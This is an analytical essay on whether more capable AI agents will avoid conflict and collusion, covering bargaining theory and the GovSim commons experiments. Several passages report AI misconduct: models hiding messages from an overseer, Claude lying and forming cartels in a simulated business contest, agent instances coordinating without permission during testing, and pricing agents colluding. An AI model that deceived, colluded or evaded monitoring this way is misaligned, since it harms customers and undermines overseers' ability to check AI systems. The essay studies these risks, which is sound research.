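# Will capable AI agents cooperate by default? The objection to multi-agent conflict risks, and the replies

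## What the report claims and what the objection says

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions with some autonomy. Most of today's agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Most also act for a person or organisation, such as a shopper, a company or an army, which researchers call the agent's principal. When agents with different principals deal with one another, their goals usually overlap in part and clash in part. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a sale, but at different prices. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive setting. People in such settings often end up with results that none of them wanted, such as an emptied fishery or a war. AI safety researchers disagree about whether AI agents will do the same, or will stop as they become more capable.

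If AI agents become more cooperative as they become more capable, then research on conflict between them is largely redundant, because AI companies are making their systems more capable anyway and the problem will shrink as they do. If capable agents can still fall into harmful conflict, researchers need to work on that problem separately.

### The report and its three failure modes

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) warns that agents acting for different people may fail to cooperate and leave everyone worse off. It is the first technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation in AI. Its more than forty authors come from universities, non-profits and companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they note that not all of them endorse every claim in it. Lewis Hammond, the charity's research director, announced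 it on 19 February 2025 in the foundation's *New Report*. He described it as a first step, a classification of risks for researchers to build on and policymakers to use.

The classification depends on the agents' goals and on whether the rest of us want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it by training one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, but together they blocked it in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

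Conflict has a much wider meaning here than usual. It covers any inefficient outcome in a mixed-motive setting, where agents' goals differ but overlap. An outcome is inefficient if some alternative would make at least one party better off and none worse off. Economists call the set of outcomes with no such alternative the Pareto frontier. Wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes all count as conflict. In one of the smaller examples, an AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If everyone's assistant does this, nobody can get a table and the restaurants stand half empty.

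Collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Many petrol stations in Germany began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017. A study that Hammond and colleagues cite found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up.

### Why a selfish player defects

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of conflict in this wide sense. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

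| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So whatever B does, defecting gives A one more point and B two fewer. B faces the same choice, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each. That outcome is inefficient, since both would have preferred 2 each. It is the only inefficient outcome in the table. Even (3, 0) is efficient, though very unfair, because every outcome that is better for B is worse for A.

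A situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all do better if none does, is called a social dilemma. Smarter players defect too, because each still gains by defecting. Two selfish players reach (2, 2) only if something changes the game, such as a contract that punishes defection or the prospect of meeting again, or if each has reason to think the other will choose as it does.

### What the report says about capability

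Hammond and colleagues never set out the objection as such, so a reader has to assemble their answer from remarks in several places.

Hammond and colleagues concede part of the objection. In section 2.1, on miscoordination, they think it reasonable to expect such problems to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. When agents share a goal, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. Problems remain where communication is too slow or takes too many resources, or where no agent realises that they need to coordinate. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents published that January, agents working together still did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. But this result reflects the agents of the time, so it gives little reason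 to doubt the trend.

They expect no such help with the other two failure modes, conflict and collusion. In footnote 7 of the same section, they warn that the agents' own objectives work against the outcome we want in these cases, and that this "may in fact lead to worse outcomes as general AI capabilities improve". In the restaurant example, people could always have reserved every table in town, but mostly the effort stopped them. A capable assistant removes the effort but not the temptation. For collusion, Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which one model tried to pass hidden messages to another inside innocent-looking text while an overseer watched. GPT-2 showed no ability to do it, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%. Those are old models, and the increase from 18% to 26% is not large, but the more capable models were better at it.

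Hammond and colleagues argue in Section 2.2, on conflict, that delegation to more advanced agents is "far from guaranteed to lead to more cooperative outcomes". The selfish incentives that drive a conflict also drive the parties to adopt AI to get ahead of each other, and the agents could then make the conflict faster and bigger. Even agents that solve our cooperation problems might have harder ones of their own, just as adults can stop children fighting and still fight among themselves. This analogy supports both sides, because adults come to blows less often than children but have weapons that can do far more damage. Hammond and colleagues also grant that AI could help to solve conflicts by searching more widely for a settlement, checking that the parties keep to it, or mediating.

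The report comes closest to a direct reply in a later passage on bargaining, which argues that some failures stem from strategic incentives, so that "general advances in AI may not solve such problems by default". Section 3.5, on commitment and trust, is less direct, but it complicates the hope that clever agents will cooperate simply by making binding promises. An agent that can bind itself to a promise can usually bind itself to a threat as well. Agents that are good at persuasion and deception, and that their owners can create or delete at will, may also inspire little trust. Section 4.1 states the claim most starkly, arguing that even capable agents that each faithfully serve their principal could together produce disastrous outcomes.

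Hammond and colleagues take a cautious position in these passages. They hold that conflict may grow with capability, not that it will, and that nobody should count on it shrinking. Someone who thinks cooperation is likely but not certain could accept nearly all of this and still ask how big the risk is, which Hammond and colleagues say little about.

### The objection, step by step

The objection has been around for some years. Allan Dafoe, a founder of the Cooperative AI Foundation who now works at Google DeepMind, coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely capable at cooperating with other advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across the board.) Written out as an argument, it runs:

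1. Conflict is wasteful: some other outcome would leave the parties better off.
2. Capable agents see this.
3. Capable agents can secure the better outcome.
4. So they will.

The argument is persuasive mainly because an agent more capable than the researchers working on the problem should find any solution they find. If researchers discover a contract or protocol that lets self-interested agents avoid conflict, such an agent should have discovered it too, and would have every reason to adopt it, since it would benefit too. AI agents may also have ways to avoid conflict that people lack. They run on code that another agent could in principle read, and they will often meet near copies of themselves, whose choices they can guess from their own.

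Each step needs its own kind of evidence. The claim that conflict is wasteful looks true by definition, given how broadly Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict", but it depends on whose preferences define waste. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) distinguishes conflict that is costly to the agents, meaning there is another outcome they would all prefer, from conflict that is costly only to us. An agent that simply wants its rival to lose does not regard the rival's loss as waste, so evidence about what agents come to want bears on premise 1. Hammond and colleagues point out that such a desire could arise, for example, from training that scores agents against each other, so that one agent's loss becomes another's gain.

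Premise 2, that capable agents see the waste, can be examined with tests of understanding and foresight. One is GovSim, a set of simulations in which LLM agents share a lake or a pasture and can ruin it. Growing capability supports this premise more clearly than the other two. Premise 3, that capable agents can secure the better outcome, falls under bargaining theory, which studies why rational parties sometimes fight even when they know that fighting is wasteful.

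### Being able to cooperate and tending to

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion does not quite follow, because an agent that can do something may not do it. Dafoe's hypothesis, read literally, is about what advanced AI will be able to do. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli distinguishes an agent's capabilities, which are what it is able to do, from its propensities, or dispositions, which are its tendencies to do one thing over another. Tilli observes that current LLM agents are not very strategic, so an agent may cooperate in an experiment only because it has not worked out that defecting would get it a better outcome. Researchers who take this for a cooperative disposition are falsely reassured, because a more capable successor may see the advantage of defecting.

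Dispositions differ between models of similar ability. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of LLM agents played a repeated social dilemma over many generations, and each new generation could inherit strategies that had worked. Claude populations cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started near 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. Hammond and colleagues attribute the gap to disposition because the models started with similar capabilities. Their judgement covers only three models from 2024, and someone could dispute how similar those models were.

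*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a cleaner case. After Anthropic added training in business tasks and in resisting adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business contest. Anthropic left that training out of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared, although the model could presumably still lie.

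According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers do not currently train LLM agents for strategic dealings with competing or hostile agents, although work on simpler learning systems shows that training for cooperation is possible. The dispositions that experimenters measure today are mostly side effects of training models to be helpful, harmless assistants. Agents that companies train to win negotiations may have quite different dispositions.

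Cooperation also depends on the agent's situation. An agent that is able and inclined to cooperate may still meet a partner who takes the 3 and leaves it the 0. So whether agents can cooperate, whether they tend to, and whether their circumstances reward it are separate questions, and evidence on one does little to answer the others.

### Leaving it to competition

Another argument for the same conclusion relies on selection rather than on the agents' reasoning: users will drop agents that cannot cooperate, regulators will ban them and rivals will outcompete them, so the survivors will be cooperative. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) address this argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, which criticises what they call an "implicit bet" in AI research, that scaling up capability will produce cooperation as it produced better reasoning and coding. They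 agree that selection favours cooperators, but only where the same parties meet repeatedly and can recognise each other, where reputation and punishment work, and where all this happens before the damage accumulates. AI agents often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and an owner can retrain an agent with a bad reputation or relaunch it behind a shell company.

The conditions are standard, and the reply seems right as far as it goes. It also suggests that better institutions for agents, such as reliable identities, could bring about much of the cooperation that the objection predicts. But a defender of the objection could claim one piece of the evidence as support for premise 3. Trivedi and colleagues cite LLM pricing agents that settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to, and sellers who keep prices high together are cooperating.

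Cooperation among agents benefits those agents or their principals, but it may harm people outside the arrangement, such as customers. Much of AI safety practice also assumes that some AI systems will not cooperate with each other, as when one model checks another's work. In August 2026, Anderson described incidents in which instances of AI agents that were meant to work independently during testing had coordinated without permission. An agent that readily adopts a group's goal is easier to coordinate with and, for the same reason, easier to draw into collusion.

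## Would rational agents avoid conflict?

Suppose two agents, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and each loses 0.1 in the fight, whoever wins. On average, a fight is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. That adds up to only 0.8, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If A takes 0.6 and B takes 0.4, each gets 0.1 more than it could expect from fighting.

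Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proved that a range of deals both sides would prefer to war exists whenever fighting costs each of them something, the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling. If A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B, A's share in these deals runs from p − c_A to p + c_B when both sides are indifferent to risk. More destructive weapons widen the range by raising the costs. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why the two sides missed every deal in the range, and not only that each expected to gain from fighting or that no higher authority was there to stop them.

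On LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate about advanced AI, defenders of the objection take this further. Rational agents that share their information should agree on who would probably win a war, so they can divide the prize to reflect that instead of fighting. If they cannot agree, they can simulate the war, or fight it over 1% of the territory, and treat the result as binding. They could inspect copies of each other to check for bluffing, or build successors that are bound to keep the agreement. They could even merge by jointly building a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals, with more weight for the agent that would have done better in a fight. Forum writers call this a value handshake. The agents don't need to share any values, so an AI devoted to human welfare could do it with one devoted to making paperclips.

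Some defenders add that agents who missed a mutual gain would not be rational. This makes it true by definition that rational agents avoid conflict, but leaves open whether anyone will build agents that are rational in this sense.

Clifton and colleagues grant that advanced AI may be much better than people at making binding promises and proving facts about itself. Building on Fearon, they ask what could still cause conflict between agents that each maximise expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. They name a handful of causes and argue informally that these are the only ones, apart from some implausible edge cases.

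### Private information

Now suppose A does not know what a fight would cost B. The cost is 0.3 with probability 0.6, and 0.1 otherwise. A makes one final offer, and they fight if B refuses. If the cost is high, B expects only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 from fighting and accepts any offer of at least 0.1. If the cost is low, B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and refuses any offer below that.

If A offers 0.3, B always accepts and A keeps 0.7. If A offers 0.1, there is a 60% chance that B accepts and A keeps 0.9, and a 40% chance of war, which is worth 0.5 to A. The low offer therefore gives A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is more than 0.7, so a rational A makes it and accepts the 40% chance of war. If war comes, A will wish it had offered 0.3, but it made no mistake, and a more intelligent A would have made the same offer. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions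 about game / decision theory*, argues that people who expect AIs to avoid all wasteful conflict often overlook that a good gamble can lead to an outcome that is wasteful in hindsight.

B cannot solve the problem by talking. A high-cost B gets 0.3 instead of 0.1 if A believes its cost is low, so it will claim a low cost too, and A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon regards this incentive to misrepresent as essential, because without it the two sides could share what they know.

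Proof would work better than talk, but B may not want to give it. In this example, a low-cost B gets 0.3 on average by fighting, and A will offer it exactly 0.3 if it proves its cost. B gains nothing from the proof, and loses if A also learns something else from it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that could prove the strength of its army by letting in inspectors, but keeps them out because they would also discover the weak point in its defences. If its rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the rival makes a low offer and they go to war.

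DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with conditional disclosure. Each side acts through a device, such as a computer program, that reveals that side's secrets only if the other side's device has already committed to an agreed response. In the example above, A could commit to giving 0.35 to any B that proves its cost is low, and to using what it learns for nothing else. A would then average 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.80, a low-cost B would get 0.35, and nobody would fight. They prove that with such devices there is always an efficient equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that wastes nothing and that no agent can gain by abandoning alone.

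This theorem is the objection's best support, because it shows that abilities software might plausibly acquire would overcome one of the main causes of war. DiGiovanni and Clifton present it as an upper limit on what advanced agents could achieve, and note that current systems lack the abilities it requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code. Today's AI models consist mostly of enormous tables of numbers that nobody can easily interpret, and sceptics on LessWrong compare swapping them to two people trying to build trust by exchanging brain scans. An agent would also have to prove that the code it showed was the code it was running.

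### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two agents may know everything relevant about each other and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a promise. In the original example, both agents know that a fight would lose each of them 0.1. Suppose A is also building a weapon that will raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. Once A has the weapon, a fight will be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to B, so A will be able to demand everything. B can get 0.3 by fighting now. A would be willing to promise B 0.4 permanently, since keeping 0.6 is better than the 0.5 it expects from a war today. But A will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger, so B attacks. Fearon argues that preventive wars come from this inability to make binding promises, not from the shift in power itself.

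Prizes that cannot be split raise the same difficulty. Two countries that want the same holy site could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem and not a separate cause of war.

Software may be good at making binding promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could submit a program that reads the other player's program, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by switching to another, because the other player's program would then defect. Similarly, if A is transparent enough, it could show B that it will still honour the deal once it has its weapon.

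But agents may learn to fight before they learn to do this. Clifton and colleagues point out that an AI needs much less skill to start a destructive conflict than to design a trustworthy successor or examine a rival's inner workings. If the abilities arrive in that order, early systems may be little better than people at solving commitment problems. Even an agent that knows how to make itself transparent might put it off if the work is slow and would let a rival gain ground. Partial progress could also do harm, since an agent may make more threats once its threats are more credible. These arguments are about what could happen, and they provide no estimate of how long such a dangerous period would last.

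### Incompatible commitments

The ability to commit can also lead to conflict. Suppose A can either commit to demanding 0.68 of the prize or stay flexible, and B can either commit to demanding 0.48 or stay flexible. Each must choose before seeing the other's choice. If both stay flexible, they split the prize 0.6 to 0.4. If only one commits, the other gives in. If both commit, they fight, because their demands add up to more than the whole prize.

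If B is flexible, committing raises A's payoff from 0.6 to 0.68. If B has committed, committing lowers A's payoff from 0.52 to 0.5. So A does better on average by committing whenever it thinks B is more than 20% likely to be flexible. B faces the same payoffs, so if each thinks the other is 30% likely to be flexible, both commit and they fight.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) compares commitment races to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. An agent that takes time to think risks facing a rival that has already committed, so each has a reason to commit early, when it knows least. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. Their formal definitions of a fair bargain differ slightly, so each later mistakes the other's reasonable demand for bullying, and they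 end up in all-out war. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify much more thought, without claiming that this outcome is likely.

DiGiovanni thinks people underrate this problem because they picture all failures of cooperation as Prisoner's Dilemmas. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players want to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation and need only a tool that gets them there. A and B, however, have a range of efficient splits to choose from and disagree about which to use. The theorem about conditional disclosure guarantees that efficient equilibria exist, but there are many, and it does not help A and B choose one. A device built to enforce one split may punish a device built to enforce another.

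Two proposals aim to reduce this conflict. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025 (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argues that agents need not hurry to commit. They could make their commitments before looking at each other's, and include a rule that punishes excessive demands only in proportion to the excess. If each claimed 51% of a pie, they would destroy a little of it and end up with 47% each. Within days the writer found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent loses nothing by also promising to give in to any rival that committed without knowing about this promise. But if agents reason that way, they again benefit from committing blindly and stubbornly. *Boomerang* describes a protocol under which commitments become binding only after a delay, and each agent may withdraw its own in response to what the others decide. The protocol is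 meant to prevent only some commitment races, and only when the agents adopt it.

The danger also depends on how much the agents would lose by fighting. If A lost 0.4 by fighting instead of 0.1, it would have to be more than 80% sure that B was flexible for committing to be worthwhile. Capable agents facing a ruinous war therefore have good reason to leave room for compromise. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects more to how confidently the argument is made than to its conclusion. That seems about right to me as a reading of the theory, though mostly avoiding conflict may not be enough if a single failure could be catastrophic.

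### Agents that want the other side to lose

So far A and B have cared only about their own shares. Now suppose that A is spiteful, and values a loss to B as much as an equal gain to itself. A fight leaves A with 0.5 and B with 0.3, a lead of 0.2. A 0.6–0.4 split gives A the same lead, so A will reject any split that gives it less than 0.6, and the range of possible deals shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.6–0.7. If B is equally spiteful, it will reject any split that gives A more than 0.6. That leaves only the split at exactly 0.6, which neither agent prefers to fighting, because any gain in satisfaction for one is now an equal loss for the other.

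Clifton and colleagues think it unlikely that an agent would care only about harming another. They worry more about milder conflict-prone preferences, such as some spite, a taste for risk or an unwillingness to forgive, because these reduce the range of deals both sides would accept and so make every other cause of conflict more dangerous. An AI could acquire such preferences through competitive training or by copying human examples too faithfully. Greater capability does not remove them, and it makes an agent better at getting what it wants, including a rival's defeat.

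### Leaving the problem to the AIs

Someone could accept all this and still think the work can wait. If developers build aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what they want, they can ask it to design successors that bargain well, and it may do this better than any human researcher. Even uncooperative agents would have a reason to redesign themselves if they thought their rivals might do the same. Researchers who study AI conflict accept that this lets them postpone many questions.

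The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* replies that development may fix how an agent bargains before anyone asks it for advice. Upbringing seems to shape how people bargain in a similar way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Average offers are typically 42–48% among Western students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. AI systems from separate developers might likewise differ over what offer is acceptable. Agreeing on a common standard would also be difficult, because each candidate would favour one of the systems, making the choice another bargaining problem. The article calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down", and suggests that today's developers may find agreement easier because they do not yet know whom each standard would favour.

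The regress is less worrying than it sounds. People with different ideas of fairness often agree on a court or a coin toss without settling what fairness is, partly because delay hurts them too. Lock-in is more serious, since even a brilliant adviser cannot undo an earlier system's irrevocable commitment. But this is mainly a reason to stop early systems from making such commitments, which is a much smaller task than solving bargaining in advance.

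### Dealing with a near copy

Defenders of the objection also count on agents meeting near copies of themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, call for a game theory of advanced AI partly because such agents differ from those game theorists usually study. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, an agent can reason that the copy will choose as it does. It should then cooperate, because both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice. DiGiovanni notes that agents who reject it can still cooperate by reading each other's code.

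The argument weakens as the agents become less alike. DiGiovanni points out that two agents may accept the same theory of rational choice and still differ in how they model the situation or which evidence they notice, so neither can treat its own decision as a guide to the other's. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, even two runs of the same training procedure can produce incompatible bargaining rules, because the runs start from different random values.

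Two instances of one commercial model are more alike than that, and probably share an idea of a fair split, which should make incompatible commitments less likely. But they work for different principals, with different instructions and private information. Even if B were a copy of A in the private-information example, A would not know how much B would lose in a fight, so A would have the same reason to risk a low offer.

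### Training in a world that does not react

Trivedi and colleagues consider how companies build AI, rather than ideal reasoners. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, tune it against a fixed measure of quality and test it on fixed benchmarks, none of which respond to what the model does. Trivedi and colleagues call this approach solipsistic and argue that even a superintelligence built this way would be unlikely to cooperate, because people, institutions and other AI systems do respond. For example, if many AI assistants reserve surplus tables, restaurants start to overbook and the tactic stops working. In such cases, exploiting a pattern in people's behaviour more aggressively makes them change it faster.

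They also sketch a proof that, under certain conditions, a change that improves an agent's results in training will worsen its results in use. The conditions include that others respond strongly and that their responses hurt the agent. This fits the restaurants, but not a supplier who offers better terms after learning that a customer pays on time. The proof doesn't show how often others will respond in ways that hurt the agent.

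A defender of the objection could reply that a capable enough system would predict these responses. Trivedi and colleagues answer that predictions change what they predict. Decades of better modelling have not made financial markets predictable over long periods, because traders act on each forecast. An agent modelling a rival that is also modelling it must also stop the regress at some point. These are good reasons to doubt that any agent could foresee everything, but a bargain requires much less foresight, and traders regularly make deals without being able to predict next year's prices.

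Trivedi and colleagues also use "cooperation" in an unusual sense, to mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. Two sellers who reach an efficient deal with each other to fix prices would not be cooperating in this sense if their customers suffer. The conclusion is therefore compatible with the claim that capable agents will reach efficient deals with each other.

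The argument is more convincing as a warning about evidence. A model can excel on every fixed test without ever having to reach an agreement with a counterpart that wants a different deal and can adapt to its tactics. Trivedi and colleagues cite a study by Akata and others in which language models that did well on single-turn tasks retaliated unforgivingly in repeated social dilemmas and failed to coordinate in games that required it. That study tested models of GPT-4's generation, so it doesn't show whether more capable models have the same weakness.

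## What the GovSim experiment shows about capability

Bargaining theory deals with ideal agents. For evidence about real agents, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

### Five fishermen and a lake

Five agents, all running the same model, play fishermen on a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

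1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The simulation removes the fish and announces what each agent caught.
3. The agents talk in a group chat, where they can propose limits or complain about each other.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run survives if the stock lasts 12 months. Piatti and colleagues instructed each agent to maximise its own income over many months, and worded the instructions to avoid encouraging either cooperation or greed.

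With h tons in the lake, the group can catch up to h/2 without shrinking the stock, because the remaining half doubles back to h. A full lake therefore yields 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12 instead, the total catch is 60, and the remaining 40 tons double to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20 tons, which double to 40. In the third month the lake holds less than the agents' usual catch of 60 tons, so they empty it.

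The group catches more if every agent shows restraint. Five agents who empty a full lake at once get 20 tons each, but if each takes 10 tons a month for a year, each gets 120. One agent can still gain by overfishing if the others help make up for it. If one takes 20 tons while the rest take 10 each, the 40 tons left double to 80. To let the lake refill, the five must limit their next catch to 30 tons, or 6 each. Over the two months the overfisher gets 26 tons and the others get 16 each. Each would have had 20 if all five had taken 10 tons both months.

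Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share a pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a shared river.

### The results in 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario, which makes 15 runs per model. They count 15 models in the text, though their tables list 16. Only five models ever survived:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All 15 runs |
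|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

Most of the other models emptied the resource in the first month, before they could talk. All of these models are now old, and the percentages come from few runs. GPT-4o's 53.3% is 8 runs out of 15 and Claude 3 Opus's 46.7% is 7, which is too small a difference to tell which was better.

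The arithmetic is the same in all three scenarios, so incentives cannot explain why Claude 3 Opus survived four of its five pasture runs and none of its pollution runs. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to follow only one quantity, the fish, instead of two, such as sheep and grass.

The GovSim researchers attribute most failures to poor foresight. In a separate test, they asked each model how much it would harvest on its own. The share of sustainable answers accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models, though even the best model gave one at most 30% of the time. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because most models lasted about a month, so a few strong ones largely determine it. Those models were probably better at most other things too.

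In a second experiment, Piatti and colleagues supplied the missing foresight by adding a sentence to each agent's memory that stated how much everyone could take before the stock would start to shrink. Average survival time rose by four months. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but the sentence also gives agents the result of a calculation they would otherwise have to do themselves. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the improvement to the numbers rather than the moral principle. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version of GovSim to study coordination, omits the hint because it would provide reasoning that agents should do themselves. Since many failing models needed only a number and not a different motive, these results support the diagnosis of poor foresight.

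Talking helped as well. When Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four best models, the agents overused the resource by 22%. With the chat, they spent more than half of their messages negotiating and usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level.

In one experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish good habits before a fifth joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The newcomer also ran on GPT-4o, so it was as capable as the others and differed only in its goal. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, or from eight runs to five. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch but cut back after the others objected.

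### A low level and a rising trend

Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim to show that advanced models did not cooperate reliably. That was true in 2024, but according to the objection, models will cooperate more as they become more capable, and poor results in a single year do not contradict that.

The trend in the same results favours the objection. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 scored zero, GPT-4 scored 6.7%, GPT-4-turbo 40% and GPT-4o 53.3%. The two smaller versions of Claude 3 scored zero and the largest scored 46.7%. If most of the failures came from poor foresight, better foresight should remove them.

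But this mainly supports premise 2 of the objection, that capable agents see the waste in conflict. GovSim is a much weaker test of premise 3, that they can secure something better, because it leaves out most of the obstacles that bargaining theory identifies. The five agents have equal rights, and they all know the size of the stock and what everyone caught last month. An equal split is the obvious deal, and each agent has a reason to keep to it because it wants future catches.

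### Have newer models solved it?

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived every run, as they had in 2024. A newer model, DeepSeek-V3, also survived every run, and its agents caught an average of 119.4 tons each out of a possible 120. The smaller GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month every time, but survived every run when given the universalization hint.

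Training now matters as well as size. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, about an eighth the size of the original study's best open model, Qwen-110B, could sustain the resource.

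The fishery can also be reduced to a very small problem. *Kant-Q* (2026) represents it with 11 possible states. A simple learning algorithm with no language model, designed to find the choice that works best if everyone makes it, settles on 10 tons each and sustains the fishery for all 12 months.

Strong models have therefore solved the original fishery scenario. There is less evidence about the pasture and river scenarios, because most later work uses the fishery. Poor arithmetic is unlikely to make today's best models fail in those two, but small changes to the game can still cause failures.

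*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models on a lake where each agent also needs 7 tons a month to stay in the game. The sustainable catch of 10 tons easily covers this. With extended reasoning off, the lake lasted 12 months in all five runs with GPT-5.4 Mini, in three with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in none with Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger model did better in three of the four model families, so the trend seems to continue. But Haiku 4.5, which is newer than GPT-4o, typically ruined the lake within three months.

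### Different partners, wording and power

GovSim normally gives an agent four copies of itself as partners. Curvo and colleagues tried mixed groups and found that an agent that understands how to preserve the fish stock can still lose it because of its partners. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three survived, and with three or four, the fish stock collapsed almost immediately. Four GPT-4-turbo agents failed in every run when grouped with one GPT-4o-mini agent. The weaker agents cut their catches once the others had explained the problem, but by then there were sometimes too few fish left.

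The description of the task also matters. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and the agents must clear it, using what they describe as equivalent mathematics. Llama-3-8B, which had failed every fishery run, survived every run in the house. The agents discussed taking turns, which they never did on the lake. So poor foresight cannot fully explain why small models fail at fishing. Clearing rubbish is a familiar chore, and the custom of taking turns made up for what the agents could not calculate.

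In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept GovSim's lake scenario and added a description of how the agents regarded one another. Groups described as friendly generally looked after the resource better than groups described as hostile, even though both ran the same model. In 11 of 12 comparisons, even telling agents that their relations were neutral gave worse results than not mentioning their relations. A model's GovSim score therefore depends partly on the prompt, and developers who deploy agents will write very different prompts.

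*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies unequal power and reports the result hardest to reconcile with the objection. Four agents share a pool that regrows as in GovSim, but they cannot talk, and part of each agent's reward depends on what remains in the pool. With equal power, GPT-5 agents survived all five runs. Borah then made one agent a king, who moves last and may take everything left. Under a king, GPT-5 groups collapsed in every run, after about four rounds on average, while groups of the older GPT-4o still survived every time.

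Simple greed does not explain this, because the king lost too. In the game with a king, the four GPT-5 agents together earned an average of 185 points. Each had earned about 231 as an equal, so the king would have done better without its power even if it had kept all 185 points.

The models did seem to understand the problem. In a separate quiz, Borah asked six of them to choose between taking as much as possible at once and a sustainable strategy that pays more over several rounds. All six chose correctly at least 92% of the time. But how long the pool lasted depended much more on how much the king took than on how well the model reasoned in the quiz. Five runs per model is a small sample, and agents might do better if they could talk. Even so, this is a clear case of agents with power failing to follow a policy they can recognise as better.

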